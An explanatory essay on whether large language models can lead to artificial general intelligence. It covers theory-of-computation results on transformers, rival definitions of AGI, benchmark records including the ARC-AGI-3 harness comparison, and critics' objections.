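# Large language models as a route to artificial general intelligence, and what results on their computational power show

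## Language models, Turing machines and what "computational power" means

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Some researchers hold that the models already are, or will lead to, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Others think the approach will stop short of that. Both sides cite theorems, some of which set strict limits on what a language model can compute, while others show that a language model can run any computer program. These results can both be true because they concern different idealised versions of the same technology. Readers need a little theory of computation to tell which version a theorem concerns.

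### How a language model produces text

Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture, which dates from 2017. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) formally defines the steps that follow.

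The vectors go through a fixed stack of layers, each with an attention part and a small feed-forward network. The attention part moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j and computes a score, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The attention part then sums the value vectors using these weights, so position i receives mostly the content of positions whose keys match its query. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector already at that position.

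After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This completes a single pass, which uses the same number of layers whether the question is trivial or very hard.

To generate more than one token, the surrounding software uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, so only the text changes from one pass to the next. If the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain of thought, later passes can read those steps, so the text serves as scratch paper.

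Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, called their precision. They also have a context window, the longest stretch of text they can take into account at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as a typical large value. When a text grows longer than the window, other software has to drop, summarise or store part of it. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, call this context management and argue that it largely determines what the whole system can compute.

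### A machine with fixed memory and a machine with a tape

The simplest model of a computer is the finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads its input once, one symbol at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. It accepts the input if it ends in a state that its designer marked as accepting.

A parity checker, for example, decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd", however long the string is. It starts in "even", and a 0 leaves the state unchanged while a 1 flips it. On the string 1101, the machine moves to odd, then to even, stays at even, and ends at odd, so it rejects the string.

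Matching brackets is harder, and no finite-state machine can do it for every string. Suppose a machine with k states could. There are k + 1 possible beginnings with between zero and k opening brackets, but only k states, so two of these beginnings, with i and j opening brackets, must leave the machine in the same state. If i closing brackets then follow each beginning, the machine accepts both strings or rejects both, although only the first is balanced. The proof requires unlimited nesting. If brackets are never nested more than ten deep, twelve states are enough: one for each depth from zero to ten, and one for failure.

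A Turing machine adds a tape to the finite control. The tape consists of squares that hold one symbol each, and it never runs out. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* needs only a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols, a starting state and a table of rules. For each state and each symbol under the machine's head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move and the next state. Three working states are enough to match brackets:

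| State | on ( | on ) | on X | on a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a closer | move right | write X, move left, switch to "Find its opener" | move right | move left, switch to "Check" |
| Find its opener | write X, move right, switch to "Find a closer" | cannot occur | move left | reject |
| Check | reject | cannot occur | move left | accept |

The machine starts at the left end of the string. Given (()), it moves right to the first closing bracket, crosses it out, then moves back to the nearest opening bracket and crosses that out too. It does the same with the outer pair, moves past the right-hand end, goes back over the four crosses and accepts. A plain counter would also work for one type of bracket, but the tape is more general because the machine can write anything on it and later return to revise it.

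A Turing machine's endless tape and unlimited running time are deliberate idealisations. They keep the definition of a computable function from excluding a function merely because computing it takes too much memory or time. As a result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some functions count as computable although they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

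### Universality and the Church–Turing thesis

Turing described a single machine that can imitate all the others. The tape of this universal machine holds another machine's rule table in one region and a record of that machine's current situation in another. The universal machine finds the rule that fits the situation, writes down the situation that results, and repeats. Because the program is stored as text on the tape, a small fixed mechanism can carry out any Turing machine's computation.

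A system is Turing complete, or computationally universal, if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. The term can describe either a single machine that accepts programs as input or a collection of machines, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Cui and colleagues call a collection Turing complete if, for every computable function, some member computes it. In this sense, "transformers are Turing complete" means that for each program, there are weights that let a transformer carry it out. A universal Turing machine is itself one of these programs, so at least one setting of the weights is universal on its own. This does not show whether a model trained on web text has such weights.

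Universality is also easy to achieve. Virtually every programming language has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watanabe described a universal machine in 1961 that has only six states and five symbols, although its tape must start with a repeating pattern on one side. Nobody would call that machine intelligent, and at most it could run an intelligent program if somebody supplied one.

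The Turing machine is important because of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that can be calculated by following explicit rules. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because it equates an informal idea with a formal definition. Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines* notes that a proof would first need a formal account of what counts as a realistic model of computation. The evidence for the thesis is that very different definitions of computability, including Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and the general recursive functions, turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and that nobody has found a counterexample.

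The thesis does set a boundary, because no machine can solve certain problems. One is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any machine and any input, whether the machine ever stops. If a machine H could do this, one could build a machine D that takes the description of a machine, runs H to find out whether that machine halts on its own description, and then does the opposite. Given its own description, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

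Turing analysed a person calculating on paper, and assumed that this person can observe only a limited number of symbols at a time and has only finitely many relevant "states of mind". The thesis therefore covers rule-following calculation. Whether everything a human mind does is calculation of this kind is a separate question. If it is, a universal machine could in principle reproduce human thought, which would make universality relevant to the debate about AGI.

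### Polynomial time

Computability in principle sets no limit on time, which makes it too weak a standard for most practical purposes. Aaronson (2011) observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable in Turing's sense, so the real question is which of them are feasible. Complexity theory makes this precise by measuring how the number of steps grows with the input size n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while searching through every possible proof of n binary symbols takes about 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000, the multiplication takes about a million steps, and the number of steps in the search is 302 digits long.

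Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below some fixed power of n. They keep this cut-off partly because polynomial algorithms have mostly turned out to be usable. Also, which side of the cut-off a problem is on hardly depends on details such as the number of tapes. This fits Alan Cobham's 1965 view, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, that the difficulty of a computable function belongs to the function itself. Aaronson concedes that the cut-off looks arbitrary and has obvious exceptions, since an algorithm with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is useless in practice, while one with 1.00000001ⁿ steps is quick at any ordinary size.

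A proof that a language model can run any program does not show that it can do so in a practical amount of time. The program may be too slow to be useful, and the model may add a large overhead, since it runs at least one full pass for every token.

### Four questions in one

"Can a language model do this?" can mean four different questions, and people arguing about AGI often answer one and then draw a conclusion about another.

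A function that describes behaviour of limited size is always computable, as an argument by Aaronson shows. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply that a given person would make at each point. The table would not fit into the observable universe, but it is finite, so a finite-state machine could produce the replies. Computability theory therefore gives no reason why a program could not converse like a human being.

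A model's expressive power is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights. Most of the theorems in the debate are about expressive power. Researchers usually prove by construction that a model can compute a function. They choose the weights by hand so that one layer looks up a symbol, the next compares it with another, and so on. To prove that a model can't compute a function, they show that no choice of weights would work.

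Learnability is whether a training procedure finds such weights from a feasible amount of data and computation. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) treats expressivity and trainability as separate fields of study. The distinction matters because training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little, so it may never reach weights that somebody can write down on paper. Aaronson reports a stronger concern from the mathematician Gil Kalai, that an efficient program that converses like a human might exist but take exponentially growing effort to find.

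The last question is whether the running system carries out the task reliably at the sizes that matter. A model that has learned the right rule may still make mistakes. If each step of a calculation is right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, a thousand-step calculation is entirely right only about 37% of the time. A theoretical construction has no such error rate. Kolaitis and Sengupta end their survey by calling the relation between formal results and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

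A positive result at one level of this list does not guarantee a positive result at the next. A computable function may need weights that the architecture cannot provide, training may fail to find suitable weights, and a trained model may be too unreliable to use. Negative results do appear to carry down the list, because if no setting of the weights computes a function, neither training nor careful engineering will produce one that does. However, what these theorems mean by "computes a function" weakens this inference, which would otherwise make limits on expressive power the strongest evidence in the debate.

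### Unbounded inputs and finite systems

When theorists say that a machine can compute a function, they mean for inputs of every length. If inputs were limited to a thousand symbols, a finite table could list any function's answers, and a finite-state machine could implement any such table, so parity, bracket matching and the halting problem would all be equally easy. Differences between machines appear only when a single procedure must work at all lengths, or when the question is how the required resources grow with the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore leave the context window out of their definition and let a transformer read inputs of any length, though they note that a real transformer's window is fixed.

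Any real computer has finite memory, and so a finite number of possible states, which strictly speaking makes it a finite-state machine. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, for example, has about 128 billion bits. A language model with a fixed context window and no outside storage is also a finite-state machine. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000 tokens, it has 10 to the power 1,280,000 possible full windows. Calling such a model "only" a finite-state machine is correct, but it does not distinguish the model from a laptop.

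A limit that holds as length grows may thus have little bearing on any particular length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how long an input transformers of different depths can handle. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot imitate every finite-state machine on inputs of unlimited length, though the difficult cases are more complicated than parity. Yet the length it can handle grows exponentially with the number of layers. According to the paper's construction, 32 layers, the depth of a small Llama model, suffice for strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers, the depth of a larger one, for strings of up to 440,000. Every four further layers double the length. For another task beyond fixed depth, deciding whether two points in a network are connected, the limits are 128 and 2.1 billion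 points respectively. The theorem about unlimited length is the same for both depths, but it matters a good deal at 32 layers and hardly at all at 80. These figures describe what a slightly idealised transformer can express, and they do not guarantee that a given Llama model has learned to do any of this.

Results that favour language models need the same scrutiny. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, for a certain class of functions and any length N, there is a transformer that handles all inputs up to that length. The number of layers stays bounded, but the vectors may have to grow in proportion to N, and a single transformer with fixed precision generally cannot handle all lengths. The proof therefore gives a family of ever larger models. Cui and colleagues argue that many proofs of Turing completeness also rely on a family of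 models, whose context window or precision grows with the input, whereas a deployed system uses a single fixed model.

Aaronson discusses a standard objection to complexity theory, that a statement about growth need not logically imply anything about the input sizes people care about, and that no finite experiment can confirm or refute it. He does not think this entitles anyone to dismiss a complexity argument because they dislike its conclusion. Scientists always work with approximate theories, and anyone who rejects the best one available should explain why. That seems right for language models too. A proof that fixed-depth models fail as inputs grow is a reason to expect failure at some input size, but researchers still have to calculate or measure that size.

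People arguing about AGI often draw two inferences from this mathematics, and both go further than the results support. The first is that language models are too computationally weak to be general. This usually takes limits on what a single pass can do with inputs of unlimited length and applies them to systems that make thousands of passes, write notes to themselves and face tasks of limited size. The second is that language models can be general because they are universal. Cui and colleagues list sixteen papers that claim Turing completeness for some form of transformer, but the inference relies on the existence of suitable weights and on unlimited memory. Anyone who draws it must also assume that intelligence is a matter of running the right program, that training will find that program, and that a finite machine can run it in a reasonable time.

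## The claim that language models lead to general intelligence

Some people say that existing language models already qualify as AGI. Others expect larger models, with more data and computing power, to reach it. A more cautious group expects a language model to be one part of an AGI system. Results about computational power affect these claims differently. For example, a limit on what a model can compute by itself matters much less if the model can pass a calculation to an ordinary computer.

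### The claim that AGI already exists

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers far exceed ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but it could already run programs with loops and conditions, which made it general in a way its predecessors were not.

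In their view, language models are general in the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input and output they handle, the languages they use and their ability to take instructions. The argument depends mostly on the ability to take instructions. Earlier systems performed only the tasks engineers had trained them for, whereas a language model can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

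Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a claim narrower than their essay's title. They limit it to tasks that can be posed and answered in natural language and have measurable results, and they ask for competence rather than excellence. They list the flaws of the 2023 models, including invented citations and simple arithmetic errors. They argue that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

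Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the case again in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, with much stronger models to point to. They informally define a general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", a definition that readers discuss in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and his colleagues hold that the best models already meet the lower two.

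Their argument rests on judging people and machines by the same standards. No individual knows everything or avoids all mistakes, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery. People infer that others understand from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and on this argument, machines should be judged the same way. Chen concludes that, to the extent that individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

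The comparison between models and humans is weakest on errors. The authors answer the complaint that models assert falsehoods by saying that humans also have false memories and cognitive biases. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that models' mistakes are completely different in kind from human ones. Another commenter adds that a professor can usually say where an answer might be weak, while a model's errors are unpredictable. If that is right, two systems with the same average score could differ a good deal in how far people can rely on them.

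### More scale, or more parts

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaling version of the claim as the prevailing belief in the industry. On this view, training ever larger models on internet-scale data will eventually produce a system that matches or surpasses human reasoning in every domain. The view relies on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size and data and its performance.

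Belova and colleagues are critics of this route, and their description leaves out how many things developers now scale. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for successful results, so it no longer learns only by imitating what people wrote. A prediction that "scale" will lead to AGI can refer to bigger models, more training by trial and reward, or more computation when the model answers.

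Belova and colleagues object that larger models bring predictable gains without reliable reasoning on tasks that combine many small steps in new ways. They find that models show real depth only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people had already worked out rigorous abstractions for a model to learn. They propose many small specialist models, each trained on one field's structured knowledge, and a small general model that splits up a question and sends each part to the right specialist. They say such a society of models could approach the breadth of AGI and would make a single general model unnecessary. The main components of this design are still language models, so the disagreement is partly about whether a single set of weights has to be general.

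Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, also treat language models as a foundation that needs four additions: embodiment, the grounding of symbols in real things, causal reasoning and memory. They note that developers can already extend a model with further training, document search and external tools, much as people consult books and use machines.

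In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then the strongest model. The same year, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac began to look for a statistical counterpart of human general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor. In a later version using scores from March 2024, they removed near-duplicates from a list of 3,862 models and compared the remaining 591 on twelve tests. They found the same pattern of positive correlations and a strong general factor. Models with more parameters (adjustable weights) tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

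A general factor describes how scores vary together across models. It can appear among weak models as easily as among strong ones, so it cannot show that any of them has reached a human level. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the tests measured intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

### What the definitions require

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) describes it as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. This leaves open which human, which tasks and how the system acquired its abilities. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, gives a stricter definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill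 a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system could know a great deal and still not be AGI because it learns new skills less efficiently than a human.

| Definition | What a system has to do | Its holders' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Perform competently on nearly any measurable information task that people can pose in language | The models of 2023 qualify |
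| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, judged by what individual humans achieve | The models of 2026 qualify |
| Mumuni and Mumuni | Learn and act autonomously, accumulate memories, perceive, reason and control movement | Current models fall short |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | No claim that GPT-6 Astra qualifies |

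OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economic work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that a score on puzzle games does not show whether a model meets that definition. Chen and his co-authors reject economic standards altogether, arguing that speed, efficiency and profitability may result from general intelligence but do not define it.

The two definitions that current models are supposed to meet also have problems. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors switch from "general intelligence" to the established term AGI as though the two were the same. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story argues that they treat the body inconsistently. They define AGI by what humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. Yet when critics say that AGI needs a body, Chen and his co-authors call this an anthropocentric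 bias. Story replies that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent without having AGI as they define it.

### The performance record

The empirical case rests on how fast test scores have risen. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When the tier opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article from the technology outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI gives the score as 98%.

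These figures come from two versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, more than half were sound, and the best model of July 2025 solved only about one in twenty.

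METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% but changed the trend only slightly.

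By May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't reliably show whether progress beyond that point is speeding up or slowing down. A model with a long horizon is also far from dependable on tasks of that length, because by definition it fails half of them.

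Newer models have appeared since GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's own results. On a test about real spreadsheets and business reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, which is a stricter measure than an average score because one wrong attempt fails the question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of many tests, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

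In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but "very low wisdom". He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the model surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Mowshowitz relies on his own judgement and his reading of user feedback rather than on measurement. Still, both he and Brown describe uneven abilities, which are hard to reconcile with any definition of general intelligence that requires human-level performance on most or all tasks.

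### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on software outside the model. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. Humans can solve every game. Soon after the test launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best model score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

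GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same set of games when ARC Prize used a different harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

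ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort made a large difference under the Standard harness but hardly mattered under the Provider Adapter. The model scored higher under the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than under the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) highlights this result and points out that many reports, including TNW's own, made a misleading comparison. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

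OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. A near-zero score may therefore result from poor memory management, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying ability.

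Whether the 99.9% score can be credited to the model depends on what counts as the model. The weights were the same in both runs, and ARC Prize describes nothing in the adapter that supplies rules or solutions, so the skill at working out the games seems to come from the weights. But the weights store nothing from one request to the next, and the system that scored 99.9% included software that preserved earlier work. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) cites Murray Shanahan's distinction between a language model and the larger system that contains it, such as ChatGPT, though Rapaport sets it aside for his own purposes. On ARC-AGI-3, the software around the model raised the score by more than 35 percentage points at every effort setting.

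ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But one can argue that the adapter comes closer to the human test. The human players had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had just been thinking, while a model in the Standard harness keeps only the thoughts it writes down. If continuous memory is an ordinary part of a human mind, a system may reasonably include it too. On this view, the 99.9% result supports the claim that a language model can be the main part of a general system more than the claim that the model alone is general.

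In another experiment, Astra used a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code, a tool the human players lacked. It built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize counts the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Objections and replies

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that an intelligent system must learn how the physical world works, largely from sensory data such as video, and use that knowledge to predict and plan. Chen and his co-authors reply that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. The ARC-AGI-3 games provide some evidence for their view. ARC Prize found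 that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions of objects and rules, then used these to plan its moves. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that language models can build some kind of world model, but weak evidence about whether they can model physical environments.

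Some critics hold that general intelligence needs a body and goals of its own. Chen and his co-authors answer that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, and that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner responds on Daily Nous that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, so the example does not separate intelligence from either. The critics' underlying concern, he says, is whether a system can adapt to feedback from its environment and form new goals in new situations. Interactive tests such as ARC-AGI-3 measure adaptation to feedback and require the player to infer the goal, but that goal is built into the game.

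Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, answered the 2023 essay within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). He placed it in a long history of premature announcements, including Marvin Minsky's reported belief in the 1960s that a summer would be enough to solve computer vision. He objected that neural networks learn to sound human without knowing what they are talking about, and that a robust system also needs machinery for manipulating symbols. He still rejected claims of AGI in September 2026, when he disputed that GPT-6 Astra qualifies, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026).

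Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that networks can learn symbolic representations without anyone building them in. They also ask whether a critic is predicting that a method will fail or insisting that an AGI must have a particular design. A good test can refute a prediction of failure, and they see no reason to accept a design requirement if a system passes the test without meeting it. Astra's behaviour in the games gives some support to both sides. It invented its own algebraic notation, a form of symbol manipulation that its designers apparently did not have to program. When it had the chance, it also wrote conventional programs to search and plan, which fits Marcus's view that a capable system will contain explicit symbolic machinery.

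The objection from data efficiency is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Freschi considers this reply irrelevant because the disparity is so large that it suggests models learn in a different way, relying on the sheer quantity of text rather than recognising patterns as children do.

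The chess reply works if AGI means performance, but not if it means the ability to acquire skills efficiently. Under the second definition, the ARC-AGI-3 results complicate the objection, because Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It learned these games from little experience, but only after training on an enormous amount of other material. A human adult also brings years of experience to a new game, so the comparison depends on whether we count a lifetime of learning or only what is learned in the new task.

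Landgrebe and Smith (2026) hold that AGI is mathematically impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they also argue that flawed and contaminated benchmarks undermine the empirical case for it. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data, so that the model can score well by recalling them.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, on which top models scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

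The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems for their high failure rate. They make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit found flaws in about 16% of all the problems. A test that rejects correct answers lowers a model's score, while contamination raises it. The audit therefore shows that the scores were unreliable, but not that they were too high overall.

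Contamination may be the more serious problem for claims about general ability. SWE-bench Pro includes private code to limit contamination. Models scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test also has longer and harder tasks, so part of the gap reflects difficulty. They also cite multiple-choice tests in which researchers hid wrong answer options and some commercial models could guess them, which suggests that the models had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in every setting.

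Supporters can point to results that recall would not easily explain. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics with no published solution to memorise, though this is the company's own account. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from a semi-private set of games, separate from the public ones. A model could still be optimised for the known test format, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warn that developers may tune a model narrowly to an exam. The audits justify doubts about particular scores, but they do not account for progress across all of these tests.

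Even perfect test results would not convince the philosopher Tim Maudlin that an AI system is intelligent. On Daily Nous, he argues that a giant look-up table like the one in Aaronson's argument could handle any task with typed inputs and outputs, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks the example shows that good output does not guarantee intelligence, even though such a table would be impossibly large. He accepts behaviour as evidence of intelligence in humans because other people presumably produce it in much the same way as he does, and he thinks that knowing how an AI system was built weakens this inference.

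Maudlin's argument is more relevant to the word "intelligence" than to a definition of AGI by performance. A machine that matched humans across nearly all cognitive tasks would meet that definition whether or not it deserved to be called intelligent. Rapaport similarly argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people treat a system as intelligent.

### What surveys of experts found

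In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey as part of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The result conflicts with the scaling version of the claim but leaves open whether language models could be part of a system that succeeds. The survey predates GPT-5 and the launch of FrontierMath Tier 4. Respondents may have disagreed about what counted as a current approach, since developers were already adding reinforcement learning to larger models.

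In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about when AGI would arrive rather than how it would be built. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

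Someone could accept this forecast and still agree with Chen and his co-authors that AGI exists under their definition. The question also did not cover whether language models would be the route to AGI. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a reason to treat the later dates with caution.

### Where computational power enters the dispute

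Agüera y Arcas and Norvig appeal directly to computational power. They respond to critics who say that neural networks cannot be generally intelligent even in theory by writing that networks are "so powerful at doing anything a computer can do". To support this, they say that in theory several networks, combined in the right way, can perform the same calculations as any given program, and that a network can learn from examples to approximate any computable function to any level of accuracy.

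The claim about approximation goes further than the universal approximation theorem, the usual basis for such claims. Under the theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer approximates the function within that margin. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem shows that such a network exists but does not guarantee that training on a finite amount of data will find it. The claim's use of the word "learn" therefore needs separate support. Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible, nevertheless accept that the theorem shows representational capacity is not the bottleneck, and so largely agree on this point with two writers who think AGI already exists.

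Their agreement does not settle what transformers can do, because the theorem allows a different and possibly very large network for each function and level of accuracy, whereas a deployed language model is a single network of fixed size. The theorem does not show whether such a model can carry out a given computation in one pass or with the help of intermediate text.

Rapaport takes AI to be the project of reproducing cognition by computation. He argues that it will fall short of complete success only if some essential part of cognition is not computable. He knows of no generally accepted argument that any part is non-computable, although he allows that conscious experience may be an exception. If he is right, a suitable program could exist, but this doesn't show that training would produce it.

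The philosopher Kenny Easwaran gives another reason not to equate universality with intelligence. He points out on Daily Nous that a universal Turing machine generally runs a program much more slowly than the machine it imitates. If intelligence involves responding well and in time, the universal machine may be much less intelligent than the one it imitates.

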